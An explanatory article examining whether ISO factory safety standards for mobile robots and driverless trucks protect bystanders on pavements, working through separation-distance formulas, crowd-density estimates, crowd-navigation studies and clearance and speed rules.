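# Factory safety rules for robots and whether they hold in public spaces

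## The factory rules and the people they were written for

A driverless truck in a warehouse and a delivery robot on a pavement are much the same kind of machine, a powered vehicle that steers itself, carries goods and has to get past people without hurting them. But the company decides who enters the warehouse, and the people there are adult employees who have had some training, keep to marked routes and know that a truck may come round the corner. The delivery robot meets whoever is on the street, which could be a small child, a man with a white cane, a runner, or someone who has never seen such a robot and steps in front of it to find out what it does. Nearly all of them are bystanders, meaning people near a robot who do not operate it and have not been told about it.

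Factories and warehouses use three kinds of rules to protect people from moving robots. Some limit the robot's speed, some require it to monitor the area around it and stop before it reaches anyone who enters, and some allow contact but limit the force. Most of these rules are in a few voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Companies now also run robots on pavements and in parks, stations and shops. How much of the factory protection still applies there depends on what the standards cover and whom they were written to protect.

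### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

The general method comes from ISO 12100, which sets out how the designer of any machine should find and reduce its risks. ISO is revising the 2010 edition. It circulated a full draft in October 2025 (ISO, 2025) and opened a later one to public comment until 14 September 2026 (ISO, 2026), so details may still change.

In the 2025 draft, harm means physical injury or damage to health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The designer first defines the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will be near it, in what space and conditions, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides whether that risk needs reducing and, if so, reduces it, repeating the process until the remaining risk is tolerable. Severity runs from a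 slight injury to death. Probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. ISO warns designers not to presume that a risk is low because no accidents have been recorded.

Risk reduction follows a fixed order. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by design, for instance by making the machine lighter or slower. If that is not enough, the designer adds safeguards such as fences, emergency stops and sensors that halt the machine. Warnings, instructions and training come last and may not replace safe design or safeguards, because people do not always follow instructions and training is less reliable than proven technical measures. Very little of that last step is possible on a pavement, where an operator can put a flag and a beeper on a delivery robot but cannot train the people who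 walk past it.

All of this also applies outside factories. The draft requires designers to consider people who know the hazard well, such as operators of neighbouring machines, and office staff who know the site's safety rules but not the machine. It also requires them to consider people who probably know neither, such as "members of the general public, including children". Designers must also consider what happens when a machine built for industry is used outside it. A risk assessment under ISO 12100 can therefore cover a delivery robot and every person it meets.

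The assessment excludes illegal misuse and behaviour that nobody could readily predict, so a designer could arguably leave out a teenager who kicks the robot into the road. It also excludes pets and property. The target is tolerable risk, defined as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so it can vary. A trained and paid worker may accept a risk that a passer-by, who gets nothing from the robot, would not, and the definition doesn't resolve this difference.

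### Three types of standard

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, so its principles apply to all machinery. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety or one type of safeguard across many machines. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from type-A or type-B standards.

A type-C standard saves a manufacturer work because a committee of experts has already done much of the risk assessment. The manufacturer can apply the listed measures and assume that the resulting risk is tolerable, without estimating each risk afresh, but only if the machine falls wholly within the standard's scope and the standard covers all its significant hazards. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, a machine built to a type-C standard that the EU has officially listed also has a legal "presumption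 of conformity" with the essential safety requirements of the Machinery Directive. This presumption does not extend to machines outside the standard's scope.

ISO 3691-4 is the type-C standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. It covers the area where the trucks operate as well as the trucks themselves. In the final draft of the second edition, ISO (2023) notes that the condition of the operating zone has a "significant effect" on safe operation, and a binding annex sets out how the site must prepare the zone.

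ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, typically arms, and ISO issued new editions of both its parts in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot on its own, as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the robot application and the robot cell, meaning the arm with its tool, task and safeguards, as an integrator installs them. Neither part covers the driving hazards of an arm on a mobile base, so the designer of such a machine has to combine documents. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues describe this problem in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025). They wanted to put a wheeled robot on a construction site but found no standard that was both specific to mobile robots and applicable across different deployments, so they had to extend the existing ones.

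ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, supplements ISO 10218 for workspaces that people and robots share. It describes four ways for them to work together. In one, the robot stays at a monitored standstill while a person is in the shared space. In another, it moves only when a person guides it by hand. The other two matter more for robots in public. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot whenever a person comes too close. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body.

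Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 includes those contact limits unchanged, so on this point the standard is technically equivalent to the document they came from. Manufacturers sell light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", but the new edition applies the word "collaborative" only to applications. Zanella and colleagues see a danger in believing that such a design is safe in itself, because it leads people to neglect other controls. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a blade. This change seems to be the most useful idea in the new edition for anyone thinking about public places. If safety depends on the combination of robot, tool, task, place and people, then moving an approved robot from a factory to a shop creates a new application, which somebody has to verify again.

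ISO 13855, a type-B standard, specifies where to put safeguards based on how fast people approach. A light curtain in front of a press must be far enough away that the press stops before a hand reaches it. Similar reasoning gives the distance at which a moving robot must begin to brake.

### Performance levels

All these protections depend on equipment that can break. If a scanner fails to detect a person or the brake never gets the signal, even a well-chosen distance won't help. Another type-B standard, ISO 13849-1, addresses such failures. It grades a control system's ability to carry out a safety function "under foreseeable conditions" on a five-step scale called the performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest) (ISO, 2023). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

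The first two columns below follow *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the safety-sensor maker Keyence that reproduces the bands of the 2006 edition. The other columns are calculated from the upper limit of each band, and the last assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run ten hours a day.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in | At worst, failures per year in the fleet |
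|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours | 365 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | 37 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours | 11 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours | 3.7 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours | 0.4 |

A dangerous failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before the robot or its operator detects the fault.

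According to IFA's summary, the level a function needs depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often and how long people are near the hazard, and whether they could still avoid an accident, for example because the machine moves slowly. In a quiet warehouse aisle, a truck may meet a person a few times an hour, and that person knows to step aside. On a busy pavement, someone is always nearby, and some people cannot get out of the way. The same stopping function might therefore need a higher level on the pavement than in the warehouse.

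The failure rate also covers only random hardware faults. For faults present from the start, such as software errors, the standard prescribes careful working methods, which do not yield a rate. IFA adds that a safety function reduces risk only if the designer defined it correctly from the start. A scanner that works flawlessly but scans above a toddler's head still has an excellent failure rate. ISO acknowledges that most of the standard's content and examples come from stationary factory machines, and that it was written without considering whether mobile machinery has requirements of its own.

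### The form of a guarantee

Every factory rule therefore guarantees that a stated harm will not occur while stated conditions hold, except at a stated failure rate. A simplified guarantee for a warehouse truck might be that the moving truck will not collide with anyone approaching it, as long as the floor is dry and level, the scanner is clean, and the person walks upright and no faster than an assumed speed. The exception is a dangerous failure of the stopping function, which at performance level d happens less than once in a million hours.

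Harm can then come about in two ways. The equipment can fail, at a rate λ, or the conditions can lapse while someone is within reach, at a rate that one might call μ. If the operator withdraws a robot after its first accident, the rate of the excluded harm, h, is at most the sum of the two:

h ≤ λ + μ

The performance level limits λ but not μ. In a warehouse, the site owner keeps μ low by levelling floors, marking routes, training staff and keeping children out, but nobody has that job on a pavement.

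Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stopping function has performance level d at its limit, one dangerous failure in a million hours, and that the conditions lapse once in 10,000 hours because a runner appears or rain covers the sensor. The sum is 101 events per million hours. If the maker fits better electronics and reaches level e, the sum falls to 100.1, so a tenfold gain in reliability lowers the bound by less than one per cent. The real value of μ for a given robot and street could be far lower or higher, and the standards do not supply it.

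### What the standards leave out

ISO is open about the limits of its promises, and the scope statements are quite specific about people.

ISO 3691-4 excludes the additional hazards that arise from trucks "intended to operate in public zones" and refers readers to ISO 13482, a standard for robots that serve people. It also excludes operation on public roads and in extreme climates. The public-zone exclusion is not a ban. A truck in a shopping street could still meet the requirements for brakes or batteries, for example, but the standard does not address the hazards that the street adds.

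The exclusion in ISO 10218 goes further. In Part 1, ISO (2025) excludes service robots, meaning robots that do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. It separately excludes hazards that arise "when the public, all ages or non-working adults have access". In Part 2, ISO (2025) repeats the exclusion almost word for word. The phrase "non-working adults" shows that the exclusion depends only partly on age. The standard doesn't cover a healthy forty-year-old customer but may cover a shelf stacker of the same age working beside her, although a robot arm would hurt them equally.

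ISO/TS 15066 "does not apply to non-industrial robots", although its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics (ISO, 2016).

ISO 13855 has the most exact limit on its scope. It applies to the protection of "persons 14 years and older" and does not consider running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2024). ISO describes the standard's approach speeds as proven in practical experience, and notes that other ways of approaching can be faster or slower. The standard therefore does not cover a ten-year-old who runs towards a robot, because of both the child's age and the running.

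These boundaries all depend on access. ISO 25874, a working draft meant to collect the requirements that industrial and service robots share, defines an industrial environment as "a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access". The definition doesn't depend on the type of building or machine. A supermarket is a workplace for its staff, but it is not an industrial environment during opening hours, though it probably becomes one at night when the doors are locked. The word "restricted" leaves some doubtful cases. Ticket barriers restrict access to a station platform in a sense, but they still let in children and people who have never seen a robot, so it would be odd to count the platform as industrial because of them.

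When ISO leaves the public out of a standard's scope, it offers no guarantee for them, but this doesn't mean that anyone tested the rule on the public and saw it fail. Some of the physics is the same in public spaces. A robot of a given weight, with given brakes, on a dry level floor, needs the same distance to stop in a shop as in a warehouse. Other conditions don't carry over, such as the assumption that everyone present is at least 14, so each condition has to be checked separately. A maker who advertises a pavement robot as built to ISO 3691-4 may be describing the robot accurately without offering any assurance that it is safe on the pavement.

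A maker whose robot is excluded from a standard must still make it safe. Under ISO's draft of the new ISO 12100, the designer looks for a type-C standard and checks whether its scope fully covers the machine and whether it deals with all the significant hazards. The designer then carries out a full risk assessment for anything the standard leaves out, or for the whole machine if no type-C standard applies. Type-B standards can help with this work. But the safe distances in ISO 13855 are subject to the same age limit, so the designer of a robot that will be used among children has to find and defend other figures.

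## How far from a person a robot must stop

A moving robot needs time to stop, and a person walking towards it keeps walking while it brakes, so it must start braking while the two are still some way apart. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops whenever the nearest person is closer than a calculated minimum, called the protective separation distance. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), or ISO/TS 15066, allows a designer to set this minimum once for the worst case or have the robot recalculate it as speeds change.

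If the calculation is right, the robot stops before anyone reaches it. People can still walk into the stopped robot, so the rule only guards against a moving robot hitting them.

### The separation formula

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the calculation from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six distances:

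Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person walks towards the robot before it stops. The robot takes Tr + Ts to stop, where Tr is the response time, in which the system detects the person and triggers the brakes, and Ts is the braking time. If the robot doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, so Sh = 1.6 × (Tr + Ts).

Sr is the distance the robot travels during the response time Tr, while it is still moving at full speed v, so Sr = v × Tr. Ss is its braking distance, which is v²/(2d) for a steady deceleration d. C allows for how far a hand or arm can get into the sensed area before the sensor reacts. Zd allows for error in the person's measured position, and Zr for error in the robot's own position.

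ISO 13855 reaches nearly the same result by another route. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula of the 2024 edition as

S = K × T + DDS + Z

K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the total time from detecting the person to the robot stopping, DDS is how far a person can reach past the safeguard, and Z is an allowance for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, but the designer may use the walking speed if the distance exceeds half a metre. If the designer measures T, they use the longest of ten measurements.

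That formula suits a press bolted to the floor. For machines that move, the 2024 edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* adds a term, SM, for the distance the machine travels while it responds and brakes. For a robot that drives at constant speed and then brakes steadily, SM equals Sr + Ss, so the two documents give the same distance if the allowances are the same. The 2024 edition calls the function "speed and separation control" and also allows the robot to keep its distance by changing course.

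### A walker, a runner and a cyclist

The figures are for a hypothetical delivery robot that drives at 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², assuming the three allowances total 0.2 metres. The robot needs 0.75 seconds to brake, so it stops 0.95 seconds after detecting someone. The second and third columns replace the standard walking speed with 4 m/s for a runner and 5 m/s for a cyclist at an easy pace.

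| Part of the distance | Walker, 1.6 m/s | Runner, 4 m/s | Cyclist, 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot responds | 0.32 m | 0.80 m | 1.00 m |
| Person's approach while the robot brakes | 1.20 m | 3.00 m | 3.75 m |
| Robot's travel while it responds | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | 0.56 m | 0.56 m | 0.56 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
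| Protective separation distance | 2.6 m | 4.9 m | 5.8 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the distance for the walker and nearly four fifths for the runner. The maker can fit better brakes and a faster controller, but has to assume the person's speed based on who is expected to be near the robot.

ISO 13855 does not account for running. That is reasonable in a warehouse, where the site can forbid running and discipline people who do it, but on a pavement young children run, and people run for buses and for exercise. Suppose the robot above has a field sized for walkers, a runner comes straight at it, and measurement error uses up the allowances. The robot hits the runner about 0.45 seconds after detection, while still moving at about 1 m/s, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

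Assuming that people move faster would make the required distance large enough. But the robot would then have to detect people nearly five metres away, or nearly six for cyclists, and slow down for everyone within that distance, most of whom are strolling or standing still. A robot that measures each person's speed could keep the larger distance for runners only, but it would rely on people not starting to run once they are within the smaller distance.

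### The same distance in a crowd

Whether a field of 2.6 metres is practical for a robot depends on how many people are around. As a crude model, suppose people stand at random, independently of one another, with an average of ρ people per square metre. An area A then holds ρA people on average and is empty with probability e^(−ρA).

The half-circle of radius 2.6 metres in front of the robot covers about 10.5 square metres. At 0.5 people per square metre, which is busy but leaves room to walk, it holds about five people on average and is empty about 0.5% of the time. At a tenth of that density, one person per 20 square metres, it is empty about 59% of the time. At that lower density, a half-circle sized for runners is empty only about 16% of the time.

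Real crowds are not random in this way. People walk in groups, which leaves larger gaps between the groups, and many of those in the half-circle are moving away from the robot. ISO 13855 has a separate calculation for when the direction of approach is known. But no plausible correction would change the 0.5% enough to make it acceptable to a delivery company.

A robot that recalculates its distance need not stop as soon as someone enters the half-circle. With the brakes and response time of the example, the distance in metres is

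S = 0.52 + v + v²/4

where v is the robot's speed in metres per second. When someone is 1 metre away, the robot may still move at about 0.43 m/s. In the random crowd of 0.5 people per square metre, the nearest person ahead is typically about 0.94 metres away, which allows 0.38 m/s. The constant 0.52 is the distance that remains however slowly the robot creeps, because a person covers 0.32 metres during the response time and the allowances add 0.2. In that same crowd somebody stands within 0.52 metres ahead about a fifth of the time, and then the robot may not move forward at all.

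### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists ran into the same difficulty while writing planners, the software that chooses a robot's path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, even though there is usually a way through that a person in its position would take.

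The classic field study, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, took place in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a robot six metres through the lunchtime crowd between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, completing 488 runs over about three months. One of the planners they tested resembles speed and separation monitoring. It drove straight ahead at no more than 0.3 m/s, predicted everyone's movement for the half second that the robot needed to stop, and chose the highest speed that seemed safe. They describe this planner as always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward entirely.

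Trautman and colleagues scaled their density measure so that 1 stands for a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, so that threshold may not match a head count taken elsewhere. Robots can also perform poorly at densities too low to stop them. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite earlier results in which performance fell threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. They argue that a robot that moves very slowly through a thin crowd, or pushes into it, has the same problem as one that has stopped.

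Other planners run into trouble at much lower crowd densities. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated factory hall with up to 50 people walking around and a robot using Nav2, a common open-source navigation package. With ten people in the hall, the robot stayed about a metre clear of everyone. Collisions began above roughly 0.016 people per square metre, or one person per 60 square metres, and reached about 2.5 per run with all 50. The paper calls this graceful degradation because the figures worsen smoothly. Many recent tests also stay well below the densities in the cafeteria. For example, *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) counts 0.2 people per square metre as high.

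### Slower robots and smaller fields

The simplest way to shorten the required distance is to drive the robot more slowly. Speed affects the formula more than once, because a slower robot covers less ground and also stops sooner, leaving the person less time to approach. The following figures use the same response time, brakes and allowances as before, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, and the random crowd.

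| Robot speed | Protective separation distance | Half-circle empty at 0.5 people/m² | Half-circle empty at 0.05 people/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2.6 m | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.8 m | 9% | 78% |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m | 40% | 91% |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.8 m | 57% | 95% |

This reply keeps the guarantee but makes the robot less useful. At 0.3 m/s, a delivery 500 metres away takes 28 minutes instead of under six. Even at that speed, somebody is in the way nearly half the time in the denser crowd, which fits what happened in the cafeteria. The gain also applies only to walkers. A runner covers 0.8 metres before the brakes engage, and so would reach a robot with a short field before it began to brake, though the robot would be moving slowly.

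A maker can also shrink the field without slowing the robot. In the example, halving the response time and doubling the braking force cuts the distance at 1.5 m/s from 2.6 to 1.4 metres. The half-circle is then empty about 22% of the time in the denser crowd, instead of 0.5%. This is the most attractive option in theory, because the person is protected just as well. But hard braking can throw off the load or tip over a tall robot, and wheels have limited grip on wet paving.

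The robot could instead monitor only the strip it is about to drive through. In the denser crowd, a strip 1 metre wide and 2.6 metres long holds 1.3 people on average and is empty about 27% of the time. This leaves people at the side unprotected, because someone standing 1 metre from the strip can walk into it in about 0.6 seconds, while the robot needs 0.95 seconds to stop.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose another way to shorten the distance in factories, where a robot often stops for other machines. If thermal cameras can tell a person from a driverless truck, the robot needs to keep the full distance only from the person. On a busy pavement the robot stops mostly for people, so this would help much less. Their cameras also detected people only up to 4 metres away, which is enough for the walker in the example but not for the runner.

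### Predicting where people will go

The formula treats everyone as if they might turn and walk straight at the robot. Most people in a crowd don't, so a robot that could predict where each of them was going could pass much closer to them.

The further ahead a robot predicts a person's movement, the less certain the prediction becomes. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes planners that mark the region around each person where that person might be next. These regions grow until they overlap and block every path. To prevent this, researchers tried to make the predictions more precise or to cap the uncertainty artificially, which helps in sparse crowds.

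Trautman argues that better prediction cannot be enough in dense crowds, because freezing occurs even with perfect prediction. When people are walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, the planner may know exactly where each of them would go if the robot were not there, but those paths leave no gap. The people would move apart to let the robot through, but a planner that predicts each person separately cannot represent this, so it sends the robot round the whole group. In the cafeteria, one such detour led into a wall.

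Experiments with single pedestrians suggest that simple forecasts add little even when there is plenty of room. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026) had a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s meet ten volunteers one at a time in a hall 3.2 metres wide. Some versions of the robot's planner reacted to distance and others to the time left before a collision. Each was tested with and without a two-second forecast that assumed constant speed and direction. Reacting to the time left improved the measured safety margins. The forecast improved them only slightly and occasionally, and the volunteers' ratings of comfort, smoothness, distance and speed did not differ significantly. All ten volunteers were men, with an average age of 22.9, and were told to treat the robot like a bicycle on a pavement, so the experiments provide little evidence about children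 or crowds.

Relying on prediction also weakens the safety guarantee. The original distance is enough for anyone walking at up to 1.6 m/s, whichever way they turn, while a smaller distance based on a forecast is enough only if the forecast is right. People who make forecasts wrong by stopping suddenly or turning back are common enough in a shopping street.

### Counting on people to make room

If people step aside for a robot, its planner can allow for that. Trautman and colleagues built a planner that modelled the robot and the people as avoiding one another jointly. They compared it in the cafeteria with a planner that predicted each person's movements well but did not account for cooperation. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. Each run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

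Without the cooperation model, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with it. A simpler cooperative planner that did not model where people were heading had 28% unsafe runs out of 89, so cooperation seems to matter more than good individual forecasts. The raw comparison somewhat overstates the best planner's advantage, because it did more of its runs in thin crowds. Reweighting its results to the non-cooperative planner's mix of densities gives about 32% unsafe runs, which is half the non-cooperative planner's rate rather than a third. Above 0.8 on the study's density scale, both planners failed consistently.

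These are large improvements, but a planner that needs an emergency stop in one run out of five still falls far short of a factory guarantee. The conditions were also favourable. Signs at the doors announced the robot, and Trautman and colleagues note that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. Diners hardly noticed their first robot in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre. Because people have to see a robot before they can cooperate with it, the team gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

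It is hard to judge how much room people will make for a robot. Sun and colleagues simulate a robot and a pedestrian approaching a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot assumes that the pedestrian will not yield, it dodges unnecessarily. If it assumes that the pedestrian will behave at the door as they did in the open room, it expects them to dash for the gap and plans to dash too. Both pass smoothly only when the planner lets each party's willingness to give way change as they get closer. The example shows how a wrong guess can make a robot too cautious or too bold, but a single simulation doesn't show that real pedestrians behave this way.

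*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much robot planners rely on people to avoid the robot. It tested five planners twice on the same 500 simulated trips, which were based on recordings of real pedestrians. In one version, the simulated people reacted to the robot and steered around it, and none of the planners had a collision. In the other, they replayed their recorded walks as though the robot were not there.

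| Planner | Collisions when people react | Collisions when people do not react |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range trajectory optimiser alone | 0% | 9% |
| HiCrowd, which follows groups going its way | 0% | 12% |
| ORCA, which expects each party to do half the avoiding | 0% | 26% |
| CrowdAttn, a learned planner | 0% | 44% |
| SARL, a learned planner | 0% | 71% |

Real pedestrians fall between the two. Most people avoid a robot they have noticed, but someone looking at a phone may react as little as a recorded pedestrian. The optimiser had the fewest collisions in the harsher version but failed to arrive in time on 15% of its trips, which is another example of the freezing problem. Every HiCrowd trip ended in either an arrival or a collision.

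A robot that stops when people don't cooperate can still collide with them, and stopping earlier can make collisions more frequent. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, tested a robot that had learned to navigate by trial and error in a simulated room of 10 by 10 metres. It collided with someone in 4.5% of trips with five people in the room and in 17.4% with ten. They then added a rule that halted the robot whenever a collision was less than a set time away. With ten people, a threshold of half a second reduced collisions only to 16.4% of trips. Collisions rose to 19.8% at one second and 30.9% at two seconds, where another 14% of trips ran out of time.

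Stopping made things worse because the simulated people steer around a robot but never slow down for it, so they walked into it. Even without the stopping rule, in 78% of the collisions with ten people present, the person was approaching faster than the robot, and in 94% the robot was within the person's field of view. Malmir and colleagues accept that a temporary stop is the safer way to fail among real people, and that the figures depend on how weakly their simulated pedestrians give way. The training also penalised the robot as heavily for arriving late as for hitting someone, so waiting brought it little benefit. The result is weak evidence about pavements, but it does show that the benefit of a stop depends on what the other people do next, which the separation formula leaves out.

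Trials among real crowds remain few and small. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates one collision-free run in an exhibition hall and calls for broader field studies. Zhu and colleagues sent their robot across a science museum 20 times during a holiday, at up to 1 m/s and often among about ten people, without a collision or a freeze. This is encouraging, but a robot that collided on one trip in seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 trips without a collision. The robot also drove only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, and Zhu and colleagues note that they would not have received permission for the experiment without that.

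## Speed limits and prepared floors for driverless trucks

Under ISO 3691-4, a driverless truck's speed limit depends on how much room people have beside its path and on whether its person detection is switched on. The site is responsible for providing that room, and the truck's maker supplies the detection. The same truck may be allowed to drive at full speed in one aisle but only very slowly in the next.

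### Zones and clearances

The binding rules for preparing the site are in Annex A of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). Schmersal, a maker of safety switches, lists four types of zone, each with its own clearances and speeds. People and trucks share both operating zones and operating hazard zones, but hazard zones lack part of the usual protection. Restricted and confined zones rely mainly on controlling who gets in.

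Clearance is the gap between the truck and the nearest wall or similar structure. A person can stand in a wide enough gap while the truck passes, but a truck can crush someone in a narrow one. An extract from the standard's table in TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a guide by a German test institute, confirms the two figures that people usually quote. Both apply where the truck has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on each side and ahead:

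- With person detection working at performance level d, the truck may drive at its rated speed, the top speed it was designed for. The place counts as an ordinary operating zone and needs no floor markings.
- With person detection muted, meaning temporarily switched off, the limit is 0.3 m/s. The place becomes an operating hazard zone, and the site must mark the floor or add extra warnings.

Someone standing half a metre in front of a driverless truck moving at 0.3 m/s has about 1.7 seconds to step aside. At that speed, the truck has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.5 m/s.

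To drive at rated speed, a truck must be able to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person, according to TÜV Rheinland. The standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. The robot in the earlier examples, driving at 1.5 m/s, needs 2.6 metres to stop for someone walking towards it but only about 1.1 metres for someone standing still, including the same allowances. A truck can therefore meet the detection requirement with a field less than half as long as the one needed for speed and separation monitoring.

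The next edition may have stricter rules for detecting people beside the truck. DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the draft that Germany's standards body published in June 2026, contains a separate test for side detection.

*Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a guide by the Austrian accident insurer AUVA, explains that sites briefly mute a truck's detection of people at transfer stations, at doors and on entry to narrow rack aisles, where the sensors would otherwise stop the truck. A truck that mutes in the wrong place can't detect people in its path, so the system that confirms it is at one of these locations must also reach performance level d.

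### A route past two racks

Suppose, as an invented example, that a truck is 1 metre wide with its load and has a rated speed of 1.5 m/s. It needs a passage more than 2 metres wide to have more than half a metre of clearance on each side.

| Stretch | Passage width | Room beside the truck | Person detection | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 3.0 m | 1.0 m on each side | On | 1.5 m/s |
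| Beside a shallow rack | 2.3 m | 0.65 m on each side | On | 1.5 m/s |
| Beside a deep rack | 1.8 m | 0.4 m on each side | Muted | 0.3 m/s at most |
| Approach to a conveyor | 3.0 m | 1.0 m on each side | Muted | 0.3 m/s |

The shallow rack takes 0.7 metres from one side of the aisle. If the truck kept to its old route, it would pass the rack with only 0.3 metres of clearance and would no longer be allowed to drive at full speed. The planner can avoid this by moving the route 0.35 metres towards the opposite wall.

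No such line exists beside the deep rack. This is common. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that rack aisles often lack half a metre of clearance on both sides because space is short. If the limit with detection muted is 0.3 m/s even where people can stand clear, a higher speed is hard to justify in a tighter aisle that staff may enter. The standard's table also has a column for a stop control within 600 millimetres' reach, presumably for places where a truck could trap someone. The site could instead close the aisle to people and run it as a restricted or confined zone. At 0.3 m/s, a truck takes 33 seconds to travel ten metres instead of 7, so the owner may prefer to move the rack.

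The truck has plenty of room on both sides as it approaches the conveyor and has to slow down only because its detection is off. In the last half metre there is also too little clearance ahead, and someone could be caught between the truck and the conveyor, so that stretch needs its own assessment.

### Overspeed detection, brakes and stability

A speed limit protects people only if the truck keeps to it, so ISO's safety requirements include overspeed detection. The drive controller adjusts the truck's speed toward a set value, while the overspeed function compares the measured speed with the limit and stops the truck if it exceeds that limit. Where the limit changes along the route, this check also depends on correctly locating the truck.

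The brakes have to work even when other parts fail. AUVA describes a braking system that engages automatically when the power is cut or the steering or speed control fails, and that holds the truck still with its heaviest permitted load on the steepest permitted slope. According to TÜV Rheinland, the control system for the main brakes must reach performance level d, and the one for the parking brake must reach level b. The 2020 edition set no performance level for steering.

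Speed also has to suit the load. In a curve of radius r, a truck begins to tip over when

v² / r > g × b / h

where g is gravitational acceleration, b is half the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. A small truck with wheels 0.5 metres apart and its centre of gravity 0.5 metres up can take a curve of half a metre radius at up to about 1.6 m/s. A tall load that raises the centre of gravity to 0.8 metres cuts this to 1.2 m/s. To keep within such limits, manufacturers draw load diagrams, which show how far out and how high a load of a given weight may sit. The standard also has a stability test on a tilting platform.

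All these figures assume a certain kind of floor. The manufacturer has to specify in the handbook what floor the truck needs, and the site has to provide it. A warehouse can prepare the floor once, when it installs the trucks, and then inspect it from time to time.

### The same rules on a pavement

In theory, a pavement can be wide enough to meet the clearance rule. *Under What Conditions Does Dedicated Space for Sidewalk Delivery Robots Outperform Shared*, by Tan and Guan, gives the typical width of a delivery robot as about 0.55 metres, so the robot needs a passage just over 1.55 metres wide. On a 1.8-metre pavement, a robot driving exactly down the middle would have about 0.62 metres on each side and, with working detection, could travel at its rated speed.

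Half a metre is enough for a standing adult, but a wheelchair needs more. Tan and Guan cite the minimum clear passage under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which is 0.915 metres. To leave that on one side and half a metre on the other, the robot needs a pavement almost 2 metres wide. On the 1.8-metre pavement, it can move closer to one edge to let the wheelchair through, but this leaves less than half a metre on that side. Workers who use wheelchairs have the same problem in a warehouse, but there the employer knows who they are and can plan the routes accordingly.

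The kerb side poses a different problem. It has no wall to crush anyone against, so the measured clearance is generous, but a person who uses that clearance may step into traffic. Tan and Guan report that pedestrians in a Pittsburgh trial routinely stepped into the street to get around robots.

Objects left on the pavement also reduce clearance. A parked bicycle that takes up 0.6 metres of the 1.8-metre pavement leaves the robot about 0.32 metres on each side. The standard's table measures clearance to a "continuous fixed closed structure", such as a wall. A lamp post isn't continuous and a parked bicycle isn't fixed, so the table, read literally, might not cover either, even though a robot could pin someone's leg against both. The robot could also knock the bicycle over. Blaise (2026), of the French occupational safety institute INRS, lists the risk that a mobile machine will hit an obstacle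 and make it fall on a person.

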